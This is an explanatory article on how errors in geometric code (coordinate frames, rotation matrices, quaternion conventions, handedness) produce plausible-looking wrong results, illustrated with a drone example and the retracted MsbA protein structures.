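# Checking geometric and spatial code for errors that look right

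## Frames, rotations and handedness

Geometric and spatial code works out where things are and which way they face. It rotates objects and converts positions measured from one place into positions measured from another. Robots, drones, video games, medical scanners and mapping software all depend on it. The arithmetic is short, typically nine multiplications and a few additions per point, and most of the difficulty is in getting signs and orderings right. A program with one wrong sign still runs and prints a position, so the mistake is easy to overlook. AI systems now write much of this code, often for people who could not derive the formulas themselves, and the person who must decide whether to accept the code may be one of them.

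Judging such code takes a modest amount of geometry, nearly all of which can be shown with one example, in which a drone's camera detects an obstacle and the drone's software has to place it on a map. *Coordinate Frames* (Sprague, 2023), a textbook chapter for beginners in robotics, opens with a similar problem, in which a robot finds a teapot one metre in front of its camera and a remote user wants to know where in the room the teapot is. Answering requires knowing where the teapot is relative to the camera, how the camera is mounted on the robot, and where the robot is in the room.

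### Three frames

A frame is a coordinate system with an origin and three named axis directions at right angles to one another. A point's coordinates are the distances to travel along the first, second and third axes to get from the origin to the point, with a minus sign for travel against an axis. The same point therefore has different coordinates in different frames. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021), a paper on detecting frame errors in robot software, calls the location (1, 2, 3) meaningless until the frame is known, and says a simple commodity robot can have up to 81 frames.

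The drone needs only three frames. Their axes follow Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, a reference document for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for robot software. The map frame follows a companion document, Open Robotics' *Coordinate Frames for Mobile Platforms*, which fixes that frame to the world and by default points its x axis east and its y axis north.

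| Frame | Origin | x axis | y axis | z axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | a fixed point on the ground | east | north | up |
| Body | the drone | forward | left | up |
| Camera | the camera lens | right | down | forward |

The drone hovers level at (10, 4, 3) in the map frame, which is ten metres east of the origin, four north and three up. It heads 30° anticlockwise from the map's x axis, seen from above. Its camera detects the obstacle at (1, 2, 5) in the camera frame, which is one metre to the right, two down and five ahead.

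### From the camera to the map

A transform converts coordinates in one frame into coordinates in another. Here every transform is a rotation plus a shift. The rotation accounts for axes that point in different directions, and the shift accounts for origins in different places.

If the camera sits exactly at the drone's origin, converting from the camera frame to the body frame takes no shift, only a change of axes. Forward is the camera's third coordinate and the body's first, so the first body coordinate is 5. The body's second axis points left, and the obstacle is one metre to the right, so the second coordinate is −1. The third axis points up, and the obstacle is two metres down, so the third coordinate is −2. In the body frame, the obstacle is at (5, −1, −2).

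A matrix, in this case a table of nine numbers, records the same step in a form that a program can use:

```
        |  0    0    1 |
  C  =  | -1    0    0 |
        |  0   -1    0 |
```

Applying a matrix to a point means multiplying the numbers in each row by the point's three coordinates and adding the products. The second row, whose minus sign turns right into left, gives (−1)·1 + 0·2 + 0·5 = −1, the obstacle's "left" coordinate.

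The step from the body frame to the map frame needs a real turn. The matrix for a rotation by an angle θ about the z axis has cosines and sines in its upper left corner, and for the drone's 30° it comes to:

```
        | cos θ   -sin θ   0 |       | 0.866   -0.5     0 |
  R  =  | sin θ    cos θ   0 |   =   | 0.5      0.866   0 |
        |   0        0     1 |       |  0        0      1 |
```

Sprague tests the general form on an easy case, θ = 90°, which takes the point (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a quarter turn anticlockwise. The columns of R are the body's x, y and z axes, in that order, written in map coordinates. Tedrake (2020) uses this as the definition in *Robotic Manipulation*, a set of MIT course notes. The first column, (0.866, 0.5, 0), is therefore the direction the drone's nose points, mostly east and partly north.

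Write b for the obstacle's body coordinates, t for the drone's position and m for the answer. The transform is then m = R·b + t. The rotation gives

- 0.866·5 − 0.5·(−1) = 4.83
- 0.5·5 + 0.866·(−1) = 1.63
- −2, unchanged, because a level turn does not alter height

and adding (10, 4, 3) puts the obstacle at (14.83, 5.63, 1) on the map. Tedrake's word for a position and an orientation taken together is "pose", and the transform uses exactly the numbers in the drone's pose. Anyone who knows where the drone is and which way it faces already has everything needed to convert its measurements.

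The obstacle's coordinates went from camera to body and then from body to map. A program can combine these steps by multiplying the two matrices once and applying the product R·C to every later point, before adding t. Combining transforms saves a lot of work in larger systems. Kate and colleagues describe an example robot for which the developers write 12 transforms, and ROS derives all 156 conversions between frames from them. The order of multiplication matters. Rotating the point (0, 1, 0) by 90° about the x axis and then by 90° about the y axis moves it to (1, 0, 0), while the same rotations in the opposite order move it to (0, 0, 1). In a matrix product the rightmost factor acts first, so R·C converts from camera to body, then from body to map.

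### What makes a matrix a rotation

A rotation matrix is a 3×3 matrix R for which RᵀR = I and the determinant is +1. Here Rᵀ is the transpose of R, with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every point where it is. Most 3×3 matrices are not rotations and stretch or skew whatever they act on.

The condition RᵀR = I combines six conditions on the columns of R, because each entry of RᵀR is the dot product of two columns. The dot product of each column with itself must be 1, so every column has unit length and the matrix does not stretch any axis. Different columns must have a dot product of 0, so they are at right angles and the matrix does not skew. For the drone's matrix, the first column with itself gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the first with the second gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0. LaValle (2020), in *The 3D case*, subtracts the three unit-length conditions and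 the three right-angle conditions from the matrix's nine free numbers, which leaves the three degrees of freedom that a rigid object has to rotate in space.

The same condition makes the transpose of the rotation matrix its inverse, so Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Applying Rᵀ to the rotated obstacle (4.83, 1.63, −2) gives back its body coordinates, (5, −1, −2). Tomasi explains why in *Rigid Geometric Transformations*. Each entry of a rotation matrix is the cosine of the angle between an axis of one frame and an axis of the other. The drone's nose is at 30° to the map's x axis, hence 0.866, and its left side is at 120° to that axis, hence −0.5. The angle between two axes is the same from either frame, so the inverse uses the same nine cosines with rows and columns swapped. To undo the whole transform, a program must subtract the shift before applying Rᵀ: b = Rᵀ·(m − t).

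Tomasi instead uses R for the matrix that converts coordinates into the rotated frame, so Tomasi's R is the transpose of the drone's. Both are correct rotation matrices, and they describe the same pair of frames.

The determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i) is the number a(ei − fh) − b(di − fg) + c(dh − eg). Its absolute value is the factor by which the matrix changes volumes, and a negative sign means that the matrix also produces a mirror image. For the drone's heading matrix, the determinant is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. UC Santa Cruz's *Properties of Proper and Improper Rotation Matrices* (2026), a set of physics lecture notes, shows that any matrix R satisfying RᵀR = I has determinant +1 or −1. A matrix and its transpose have equal determinants, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the square of R's determinant must be 1. Every such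 R with determinant −1 combines a mirror reflection with a rotation, possibly by zero degrees.

A small mirror shows what the second condition rules out:

```
        | 1    0    0 |
  S  =  | 0   -1    0 |
        | 0    0    1 |
```

S swaps left and right. Its columns are perpendicular and have unit length, so it passes the first condition, but its determinant is −1. It sends the obstacle's body coordinates (5, −1, −2) to (5, 1, −2) without changing the distance from the origin. Tomasi notes that flipping two axes is a rotation, a half turn about the third axis, but no rotation can flip just one axis or all three.

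### Handedness

A mirror changes a frame's handedness. Sprague gives the usual recipe for the right-hand rule, in which the index finger of the right hand points along the positive x axis and the palm curls towards the positive y axis. The frame is right-handed if the thumb then points along positive z, and left-handed if the recipe works only with the left hand.

No rotation in three dimensions can align a left-handed frame with a right-handed one, just as no amount of turning makes a left glove fit the right hand. Flat drawings are poor preparation for this. The y axis usually points up on paper and down on a computer screen, but turning one pair of axes over makes it match the other. Turning over a three-dimensional frame in the same way would require a fourth spatial dimension.

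The determinant gives a numerical test for handedness. The matrix whose columns are a frame's three axes, written in the coordinates of a right-handed frame, has determinant +1 if the frame is right-handed and −1 if it is left-handed. The columns of C are the camera's axes in body coordinates: right is (0, −1, 0), down is (0, 0, −1) and forward is (1, 0, 0). The determinant of C is +1, so the camera frame is right-handed like the body frame, even though the two look very different. A frame with x forward, y right and z up looks closer to the body frame because only one axis has changed, but its determinant is −1, so it is left-handed.

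Open Robotics requires right-handed frames throughout ROS. The sign of an angle also follows the right-hand rule. When the thumb points along the axis, the fingers curl in the positive direction. If the axis points up, positive angles are anticlockwise when seen from above, which is why the drone's heading is +30°.

### Unit quaternions

Many programs store a rotation as a quaternion, which takes four numbers where a matrix takes nine. The idea rests on a fact that the University of Illinois' *3D Rotations*, a chapter of a robotics textbook, concedes may come as a surprise: every rotation in space, however complicated the sequence of turns that led to it, amounts to one turn by some angle θ about some axis. If (a₁, a₂, a₃) is a vector of length one along that axis, the quaternion is

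q₀ = cos(θ/2), q₁ = a₁·sin(θ/2), q₂ = a₂·sin(θ/2), q₃ = a₃·sin(θ/2).

The half angles are easy to forget. For the drone, θ is 30° and the axis is (0, 0, 1), so the quaternion is (cos 15°, 0, 0, sin 15°) = (0.966, 0, 0, 0.259). Some authors, including Sprague, write q₀ last.

The rotation matrix for a quaternion, in the form that *Quaternion Rotations, Claude, and Lean* gives, is:

```
        | 2(q0² + q1²) - 1    2(q1q2 - q0q3)      2(q1q3 + q0q2)   |
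  R  =  | 2(q1q2 + q0q3)      2(q0² + q2²) - 1    2(q2q3 - q0q1)   |
        | 2(q1q3 - q0q2)      2(q2q3 + q0q1)      2(q0² + q3²) - 1 |
```

With the drone's numbers, the top left entry is 2·0.933 − 1 = 0.866 and the entry to its right is −2·0.966·0.259 = −0.5. Both match the heading matrix above.

The formula yields a rotation only if the quaternion has unit length, meaning that the squares of its four numbers add up to 1. If someone copies the drone's quaternion by hand as (0.97, 0, 0, 0.26), the squares add up to 1.0085, and the columns of the resulting matrix are 1.6 to 1.7 percent too long. This places the obstacle about nine centimetres too far from the drone. Programs normally avoid this error by dividing all four numbers by the quaternion's length before using them.

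*Converting between quaternions and rotation matrices* (2025) notes that the unit quaternions q and −q represent the same rotation. The minus signs cancel because every term in the formula that contains a component of q multiplies two components together. The negative of the drone's quaternion, (−0.966, 0, 0, −0.259), describes a clockwise turn of 330°, which leaves the drone facing the same way as an anticlockwise turn of 30°.

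Open Robotics ranks quaternions first among ways to represent rotations because they are compact and have no singularities, which are orientations at which a representation breaks down. Sprague acknowledges that they are not very intuitive. Few people could look at (0.966, 0, 0, 0.259) and tell that it describes a drone pointing somewhat north of east.

### Two wrong answers

Suppose the drone's code makes one mistake, applying Rᵀ instead of R in the last step. The rotation then gives (3.83, −3.37, −2), and after the shift the code reports the obstacle at (13.83, 0.63, 1), which is 5.1 m from its true position. Because Rᵀ rotates by 30° clockwise, the reported position is where the obstacle would be if the drone were heading 30° to the other side of the x axis. The horizontal direction from the drone to the obstacle is therefore wrong by 60°.

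In a second version, R is correct, but the programmer has overlooked that the body's y axis points left and copied the camera's "right" coordinate without changing its sign. The body coordinates become (5, 1, −2) and the map position becomes (13.83, 7.37, 1), which is 2 m from the true position and off in direction by about 23°. This code treats the body frame as x forward, y right and z up, which is the left-handed frame described above, so its error is a reflection, whereas the first version's error was a rotation. This difference determines which checks can catch each error.

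| Version | Obstacle on the map | Error | Distance from drone | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (14.83, 5.63, 1) | none | 5.48 m | 1 m |
| Heading rotation transposed | (13.83, 0.63, 1) | 5.1 m | 5.48 m | 1 m |
| Sign of "left" missed | (13.83, 7.37, 1) | 2 m | 5.48 m | 1 m |

The three answers agree exactly in the last two columns. Neither a rotation nor a mirror changes lengths, so all three lie √(5² + 1² + 2²) = √30 ≈ 5.48 m from the drone. Both mistakes also leave the vertical coordinate unchanged.

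Both wrong answers are near misses, meaning wrong results that keep enough features of the right one to pass a casual check. Like the real obstacle, (13.83, 0.63, 1) and (13.83, 7.37, 1) are about five and a half metres from the drone and two metres below it, so someone who knows only that distance and height would accept either. A drone using either position could fly into the real obstacle at (14.83, 5.63, 1). Forgetting to add the drone's position would be much less dangerous, because the obstacle would appear at (4.83, 1.63, −2), two metres underground, and even a reviewer who knew no geometry would notice the error.

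## Why a wrong transform looks right

The arithmetic behind both of the drone's wrong answers was right, but the code followed rules that are correct somewhere else. Tomasi's R is the transpose of the drone's, and a body frame with x forward, y right and z up is standard in Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine. Rules like these are conventions, choices that mathematics leaves open. A program with no mathematical errors can still misplace the obstacle if one part follows one convention and another part, or the incoming data, follows a different one.

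### Eight choices

A person or AI model writing the drone's code has to get at least eight conventions right, and current software differs on each.

| Choice | One system | Another system |
|---|---|---|
| Axis directions | MuJoCo (physics simulator): z up | BVH (motion-capture files): y up |
| Handedness | ROS: right-handed | Unreal Engine: left-handed |
| Direction of a camera's transform | ROS: camera to parent frame | OpenCV (computer vision): world to camera |
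| Turning the object or the axes | MATLAB's robotics toolbox: a quaternion gives R | MATLAB's aerospace toolbox: the same quaternion gives Rᵀ |
| Order of multiplication for p and q | Eigen (C++ mathematics): q acts first | DirectXMath (Microsoft graphics): p acts first |
| Euler angles labelled "xyz" | SciPy (Python science library): axes stay fixed | MuJoCo: axes turn with the object |
| Quaternion storage | SciPy and ROS: q₀ last | MuJoCo: q₀ first |
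| Angles | PhysX (physics engine): radians | USD (3D scene files): degrees |

A coordinate conversion can get the up axis right and still be wrong. NVIDIA's *Coordinate Frame and Rotation Conventions*, a guide to one of the company's robotics projects, lists MuJoCo as z-up and BVH files as y-up. To convert from BVH to MuJoCo, a programmer may just swap the second and third coordinates. Swapping two axes produces a mirror image, so a recorded person still walks upright but waves with the wrong hand. Between two right-handed frames, the correct conversion also changes a sign, so that (x, y, z) becomes (x, −z, y).

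This problem also occurs with cameras. OpenCV's camera frame matches the drone's, with y down and z forward. In OpenGL, a graphics interface, the camera conventionally looks along negative z and y points up, so the obstacle at (1, 2, 5) would have coordinates (1, −2, −5). The two frames differ by a half turn about the x axis. Code that omits the half turn still applies a valid rotation, so checking that the transform is a rotation won't catch the error.

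Euler angles describe an orientation as three successive turns about named axes. The result depends on the order of the turns and on whether the axes stay fixed in space or turn with the object. SciPy uses lower-case letters for fixed axes and capitals for axes that turn, while MuJoCo does the reverse. Both accept "xyz" with the same three angles, but they generally produce different orientations. A post by jianlin_wang_lynn on NVIDIA's forum, *Change the coordinate in Isaac SIm*, described a similar mismatch between two of the company's simulators. One converted angles in the order xyz and the other in zyx, and settings that worked in the first did not work in the second.

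The resulting error can be small. If the drone heads 30° as before and also dips its nose by 10°, applying the two turns in the wrong order moves the obstacle by 22 cm, which a reviewer could easily mistake for sensor noise. If the drone hovers level, only one angle is nonzero, so there is no error.

Mixing up degrees and radians causes a larger error, but the output looks just as plausible. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Conventions*, written for an older version of the simulator, lists degrees for USD and radians for PhysX, both of which Isaac Sim uses. If the drone's code passes 30 to a cosine function that expects radians, the angle becomes four full turns plus 279°. The obstacle lands at (9.78, −1.09, 1), 8.4 m from where it should be, but its distance from the drone (5.48 m) and its height (1 m) are still correct.

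### "From parent to child"

People can get the direction of a transform wrong even when they know which one they want, because the usual words for it, "from" and "to", have two meanings. ROS arranges frames in a tree, where the map might be the parent and the drone's body its child. A comment in ROS's *TransformStamped* message describes the transform between them as going "from" the parent frame "to" the child frame. But the numbers in the message are the drone's pose in the map, which converts coordinates in the other direction, from the body frame to the map frame.

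Both descriptions are defensible. Sliding the map's axes by (10, 4, 3) and turning them by 30° lines them up with the drone's axes, and that motion goes from parent to child. ROS's *Tf2*, the overview of the ROS transform library, distinguishes this kind of transform, which moves a frame, from one that transforms data. It adds that the two are inverses and that the messages describe the frame.

The overview then seems to misapply its own distinction. In its example, frame A lies one metre below frame B, and the transform from A to B is positive. A point at height 2 in B is at height 3 in A, so converting data from B to A adds one metre, which is the original value. The overview instead calls for the inverse, which applies to data going from A to B. Its next sentence contradicts this by correctly having the height increase.

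Users have run into the same ambiguity. In *Disagreement between TransformStamped comment and sendTransformMessage?*, a user on an archived ROS forum points out that the message comment has the transform going from parent to child, while the documentation of a function that sends the message has it going from child to parent. From experience, the user trusted the function's documentation, and had lost time because of the comment. In *Nomenclature of tf_echo and tf_listener*, another user read the output of a ROS command as the position of one simulated turtle relative to a second, while the tutorial read it as the position of the second relative to the first. MathWorks' *TransformStamped*, which documents the MATLAB version of the message, describes what appears to be the child frame as the one "to transform point into", which is backwards for the numbers in the message.

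A reader who takes "from map to body" as a statement about data will invert the transform before applying it to the obstacle. For the drone, this puts the obstacle at (−6.83, −1.83, −5), five metres underground, which anyone would notice. The same mistake is more dangerous when the shift is small. If the camera sat 10 cm in front of the drone's centre and its axes matched the body's, inverting the transform between them would put every obstacle 20 cm too close, and no single position would look odd.

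The ROS function that looks up a transform makes the same mistake easy. It takes two frame names as text, target first and source second, and a call with the names swapped is still valid but returns the inverse transform. Where possible, ROS recommends using a function that reads the source frame from the data itself.

### A simulator that changed its quaternion order

The storage order of a quaternion can change between versions of the same software. Programmers usually call q₀ "w" and the other three numbers x, y and z, so the two orders are wxyz and xyzw.

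Isaac Lab is NVIDIA's open-source framework for training robots in simulation. Its quaternion order changed from wxyz in version 2 to xyzw in version 3.0, which *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presented in November 2026 as the latest release. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab 3.0 Beta* explains that PhysX and two newer components already used xyzw, so the framework was constantly converting between the two orders. NVIDIA expected the change to break custom code that bypassed Isaac Lab's math module.

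NVIDIA users had already made the opposite switch, from xyzw in the earlier Isaac Gym to wxyz in the robot-learning extensions of Isaac Sim. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* reminds users to reorder the quaternion components they feed to controllers trained in Isaac Gym.

Reordering a quaternion's four numbers leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so a unit quaternion in the wrong order is still a unit quaternion, but it describes a different rotation. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) means no rotation in the old order, (w, x, y, z). In the new order, (x, y, z, w), it means a half turn about the x axis, so an object with that setting starts upside down.

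The drone's quaternion, (0.966, 0, 0, 0.259), represents a level 30° turn. If a program reads it in xyzw order, it takes 0.259 as w, and the result is a 150° roll about the x axis. The obstacle moves to (15, 5.87, 4.23). On a map seen from above, that is only 29 cm from the true position. But the height is wrong by 3.2 m, which puts the obstacle above the drone when it is really below.

NVIDIA's *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0* offers a script that searches a user's code for quaternions in the old component order, and describes it as "not a bulletproof tool". The script looks for groups of four numbers whose squares add up to about 1, then infers the likely order from clues such as a first number of 1 or 0.707. The result can be wrong because (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707) is a quarter turn about z in the old order and about x in the new one, and four-component colours can look like quaternions too. A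 second tool issues a warning when a running program reads quaternion data in one particular way. The programmer then has to work out, line by line, which order the code requires.

NVIDIA also removed Isaac Lab's function for converting between the two orders, so old calls to it now stop the program with an error. But if programmers wrote their own one-line conversion, it still runs and now scrambles numbers that arrive in the right order. NVIDIA's own guide to conventions lists Isaac Lab under wxyz, which is right for version 2 but wrong for 3.0. An AI model trained on such pages, or on code for version 2, may well produce the old order in a new project.

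### Two quaternion multiplications

Multiplying two quaternions combines two rotations, much as multiplying two matrices does, but there are two conventions for quaternion multiplication. Sommer, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2018) trace how both arose and argue for using only one in *Why and How to Avoid the Flipped Quaternion Multiplication*.

Hamilton's quaternion product, written ·, gives i · j = k, where i, j and k are (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The flipped product, written ⊗, reverses the order of the factors, so p ⊗ q = q · p and i ⊗ j = −k. In components, the two products differ only in the sign of the cross-product term.

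The split comes from the difference between moving an object and moving the axes. Turning an arrow that points along the x axis 30° anticlockwise multiplies its coordinates by the rotation matrix R, which gives (0.866, 0.5, 0). Turning the axes 30° anticlockwise instead multiplies the arrow's coordinates by the transpose, Rᵀ, which gives (0.866, −0.5, 0).

Spacecraft engineers mostly use matrices that convert world coordinates into the coordinates of the turned spacecraft. But their quaternions came from the usual half-angle formula, which describes turning the object, so each quaternion was paired with the transpose of the matrix that turns the object. Transposing a product reverses its order, (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ, so the matrix for p · q was the matrix for q times the matrix for p. Engineers who multiplied long chains of rotations repeatedly made mistakes because of this reversal.

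In an influential 1993 survey, the aerospace engineer Malcolm Shuster promoted the flipped quaternion multiplication, which he called "natural". It lets quaternions multiply in the same order as the corresponding rotation matrices. Much of the spacecraft literature and part of robotics adopted it, while mathematics, physics and computer graphics kept Hamilton's multiplication.

Sommer and colleagues think the engineers could more simply have kept Hamilton's multiplication and stored the inverse, by changing the sign of the quaternion's last three numbers. They suspect someone originally copied the half-angle formula without noticing that it described turning the object, but concede that this is hard to verify.

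Both multiplications can do the same things, so the argument is about their practical drawbacks. Hamilton's is about 150 years older, and Sommer and colleagues found it in every online encyclopedia and almost every software library they checked. One of those libraries came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the institution most associated with the flipped version. The exception was DirectXMath, whose multiplication function takes p and q and returns q · p. Their own proposal also has a drawback, since it puts an unfamiliar minus sign in the half-angle formula for anyone who converts from world to body. They accept that the few people who read such quaternions by eye have a real reason to prefer the flipped product, and advise them to look at an axis and an angle instead.

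A formula copied from one camp to the other fails because its multiplication sign silently changes meaning. Take the drone with a 30° heading and its nose 10° down. The heading quaternion is (0.966, 0, 0, 0.259) and the tilt quaternion is (0.996, 0, 0.087, 0). Their products are

- Hamilton: (0.962, −0.023, 0.084, 0.258)
- flipped: (0.962, 0.023, 0.084, 0.258)

The second quaternion product differs from the first in the sign of one small number. Converted to a matrix with the usual formula, it moves the obstacle by 22 cm, as the swapped turns did earlier, because it is the same mistake in a different notation.

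Formulas that track motion can go wrong more dramatically. A program can update its estimate of a drone's orientation, stored as a quaternion q, using the turning rate ω measured by a gyroscope. In an example from Sommer and colleagues, the rate of change of q is −½ q ⊗ ω in the flipped convention and ½ q · ω in Hamilton's. If someone copies the first formula into a program that uses Hamilton's multiplication, the minus sign is wrong, and the estimated orientation turns the opposite way to the real drone.

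Sommer and colleagues give two short tests for finding out what a program does:

- Multiply i by j. The answer k means Hamilton's multiplication, and −k means the flipped one.
- Convert the quaternion (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707), with q₀ first, into a matrix. The usual conversion gives the matrix on the left below, and the reversed conversion gives its transpose, on the right.

```
        | 0   -1    0 |              |  0    1    0 |
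        | 1    0    0 |              | -1    0    0 |
        | 0    0    1 |              |  0    0    1 |
```

A program needs both tests because the choice of quaternion multiplication is independent of the choice of matrix conversion. Quaternion products keep the same order as matrix products when Hamilton's multiplication is used with the usual conversion, or the flipped multiplication with the reversed conversion. The other two combinations reverse the order. Sommer and colleagues found one of them in MATLAB's aerospace toolbox, which uses Hamilton's multiplication with the reversed conversion. MATLAB's robotics toolbox uses the usual conversion.

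The tests take a few lines of code and little theory, and they can be quicker than reading documentation. Sommer and colleagues challenge readers to work out which quaternion multiplication Eigen uses, then answer with a ten-line program that prints the k component of i times j. The result is 1, so Eigen follows Hamilton's convention. Writing the program also requires knowing that Eigen accepts a quaternion's components with w first but stores them with w last.

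The blogger possiblywrong reaches much the same verdict in *Beware the "Natural" Quaternion*, after losing working time to the flipped version, which the post calls the quaternion's "evil twin". The post treats a rotation as a programmer would, as a function that takes a vector and returns a vector. Whether the user imagines the object or the axes turning doesn't affect that arithmetic, and matters only when someone creates the rotation from angles or other data. The blogger notes that nearly everyone writes a rotation matrix to the left of the vector, and that combining two rotations follows the same pattern, so (r₁r₂)(v) is r₁(r₂(v)). On this view, the second quaternion was unnecessary and not especially natural. Agreement on matrices is not quite as complete as the post suggests, since DirectXMath writes the vector on the left, but it is much closer than the agreement on quaternions.

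### Valid matrices and cancelling mistakes

These mistakes are hard to see because many of them produce another valid rotation. The transpose of a rotation matrix is a rotation matrix, and so is the product of two rotation matrices in either order. A unit quaternion with its components reordered still represents a rotation. An angle in the wrong unit also gives a rotation, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ. In all these cases, the resulting 3×3 matrix passes both conditions for a rotation: it is orthogonal and its determinant is 1. A handedness error fails the determinant condition, but a program that never computes the determinant will not detect it.

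The code gives little away either. In Python, where @ multiplies matrices and .T transposes them, the drone's two mistakes look like this:

```
m = R @ b + t                   # correct
m = R.T @ b + t                 # heading rotation transposed

b = [c[2], -c[0], -c[1]]        # correct
b = [c[2],  c[0], -c[1]]        # sign of "left" missed
```

The second mistake is a single missing character. The computer stores camera, body and map coordinates all as lists of three numbers, so every one of these lines runs. Even a reader who knows the geometry cannot tell whether R.T is wrong without checking which way R was meant to convert.

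Two mistakes can also cancel. Suppose the drone's compass measures angles clockwise, as compasses normally do, and so reports the 30° anticlockwise heading as −30°. The programmer forgets to change the sign, so the code builds Rᵀ instead of R. If the programmer also transposes the matrix by mistake, the result is R again and the obstacle is in the right place.

| Sign of heading | Matrix | Obstacle on the map | Error |
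|---|---|---|---|
| corrected | as built | (14.83, 5.63, 1) | none |
| not corrected | transposed | (14.83, 5.63, 1) | none |
| not corrected | as built | (13.83, 0.63, 1) | 5.1 m |
| corrected | transposed | (13.83, 0.63, 1) | 5.1 m |

While the drone flies level, the two errors cancel at every heading, so level test flights won't expose them. If a reviewer removes the stray transpose, the obstacle jumps by 5.1 m. The repair then looks wrong, and the reviewer may well put the transpose back. Trial and error naturally produces such pairs, because a programmer or AI model that keeps changing signs until a test passes can't tell whether the last change removed a mistake or added a second one.

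The cancellation may also fail later, even if nobody changes the code. If the drone dips its nose by 10°, the transpose reverses the tilt as well as the heading, but the tilt already had the right sign. The code then puts the obstacle at (15.10, 5.63, 1.87) instead of its true position, (14.46, 5.42, 0.16), an error of 1.8 m, mostly in height.

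## Recorded errors and the error rate of AI models

In published research, too, a second error can hide the first. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of two bacterial proteins. All five were wrong because a small program had swapped pairs of measurements, and the group retracted them in 2006 and 2007.

### Five papers and a mirrored protein

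MsbA and EmrE are proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes, and proteins of this kind help bacteria resist antibiotics. Chang's group worked out their shapes by X-ray crystallography. In this method, a crystal of the protein scatters an X-ray beam into a pattern of spots. Software turns the brightness of the spots into a three-dimensional map of the protein's electrons, and a researcher fits a model of the protein into the map.

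Each spot in the diffraction pattern has a label of three whole numbers, (h, k, l), and a partner on the opposite side, (−h, −k, −l). Heavy atoms such as mercury, which researchers soak into the crystal, make one spot in each pair slightly brighter than the other. The sign of that difference helps to tell the protein from its mirror image. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, traces the error to an in-house program that converted brightness into the numbers that later software needs. The program gave each spot its partner's value, which reversed the sign of every difference.

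The next step could have exposed the swap. Software uses the differences to locate the heavy atoms, but it always finds two equally good solutions, one with the atoms at (x, y, z) and one with them at (−x, −y, −z). Crystallographers try both and keep the one that gives a readable map.

| Measured pairs | Heavy-atom positions | Map |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | readable |
| correct | all signs reversed | nonsense |
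| swapped | correct | nonsense |
| swapped | all signs reversed | readable, but mirrored |

The usual procedure therefore still produced a readable map from the swapped data. The error was a reflection, like the drone's missing minus sign, and no rotation can undo a reflection.

Jeffrey repeated the mistake on purpose, using data from two other proteins. The software's quality statistics were almost identical for the correct and the swapped data, and the two maps were equally clear. Fine detail revealed the error, because the amino acids in proteins all have the same handedness and a sharp mirrored map shows the opposite one. Sharpness, or resolution, is measured in ångströms (Å, ten-millionths of a millimetre), and smaller numbers mean sharper maps. Jeffrey could still see which way the protein's helices wound at 3.8 Å, but this became very difficult at 4.5 Å, the resolution of Chang's 2001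 paper.

Chang's group then fitted a normal protein model into the mirrored map, and it fitted badly. The usual warning sign is a high free R factor, which measures how far a model's predictions are from measurements kept out of the fitting. It averaged 33% for comparable structures, ranging from 22% to 45%, and the group's first model of MsbA was at the upper end. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies, which lowered the free R factor by seven percentage points. According to Jeffrey, it fell because the extra copies gave the atoms more freedom to drift away from a model that was wrong. The group had also picked the held-out measurements at random. Because the crystal contained repeated copies of the protein, some of those measurements were closely related to the ones used for fitting.

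Comparing the result with a known structure might not have helped either. Part of MsbA resembles part of another protein, HisP, whose structure was already known. Jeffrey counted how many atoms in each version of MsbA could be lined up with HisP:

| Source of the MsbA | Correct structure | Wrong structure |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 90 atoms | 44 atoms |
| *Salmonella* | 176 atoms | 195 atoms |

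For the *Salmonella* protein, the wrong structure did better. Jeffrey suggests this was because the group knew about the resemblance before it built the models. Checking work against a known answer is a weaker test if the people who did the work already knew the answer.

### How the error came out

Some specialists doubted Chang's structure from the start. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that his team "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In a *Science* news report quoted in the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007), David Clarke of the University of Toronto said that his team had struggled to get journals to accept biochemical experiments that contradicted the structure, and that grant applicants with conflicting results had "a rough time".

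Evidence from outside the group's software settled the matter. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein, and it did not match the group's. The group's EmrE structure had also conflicted with an independent map made by electron microscopy of frozen samples. According to *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, one of the two recalculated EmrE structures now fits that map extremely well, while the other still shows the protein in an unnatural state.

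Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew the three *Science* papers on 22 December 2006 (*Retraction*, 2006), and the other two retractions followed in 2007. The first paper had stood for more than five years. Gawrylewski reports that the five papers had 729 citations between them by then. Chang said the fault was about ten lines of code and that he had trusted the program's output as he would a social security number.

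Jeffrey is less inclined to blame the program. He thinks the slip was simple and the researchers should have caught it when they fitted the model to the map, but they paid more attention to getting the free R factor into a publishable range. Tom Terwilliger, a crystallographer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued on a mailing list that journals and databases should require the paired measurements themselves. If Chang's group had deposited them, others could have found the problem and possibly corrected it.

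### A bug that a later change exposed

Errors of this kind also survive in code that many people can read. *Geometry Types for Graphics Programming* (Geisler, Yoon et al., 2020) describes one in LÖVR, a framework for building virtual-reality programs. A variable held coordinates in one frame, but the code used them as if they were in another. The bug caused no apparent problems until the developers changed the rendering method, which, in a maintainer's words, "amplified the problems". The maintainer also had to correct the documentation and example programs, which contained the same mistake. Anyone who had started a project from one of those examples may have copied the mistake.

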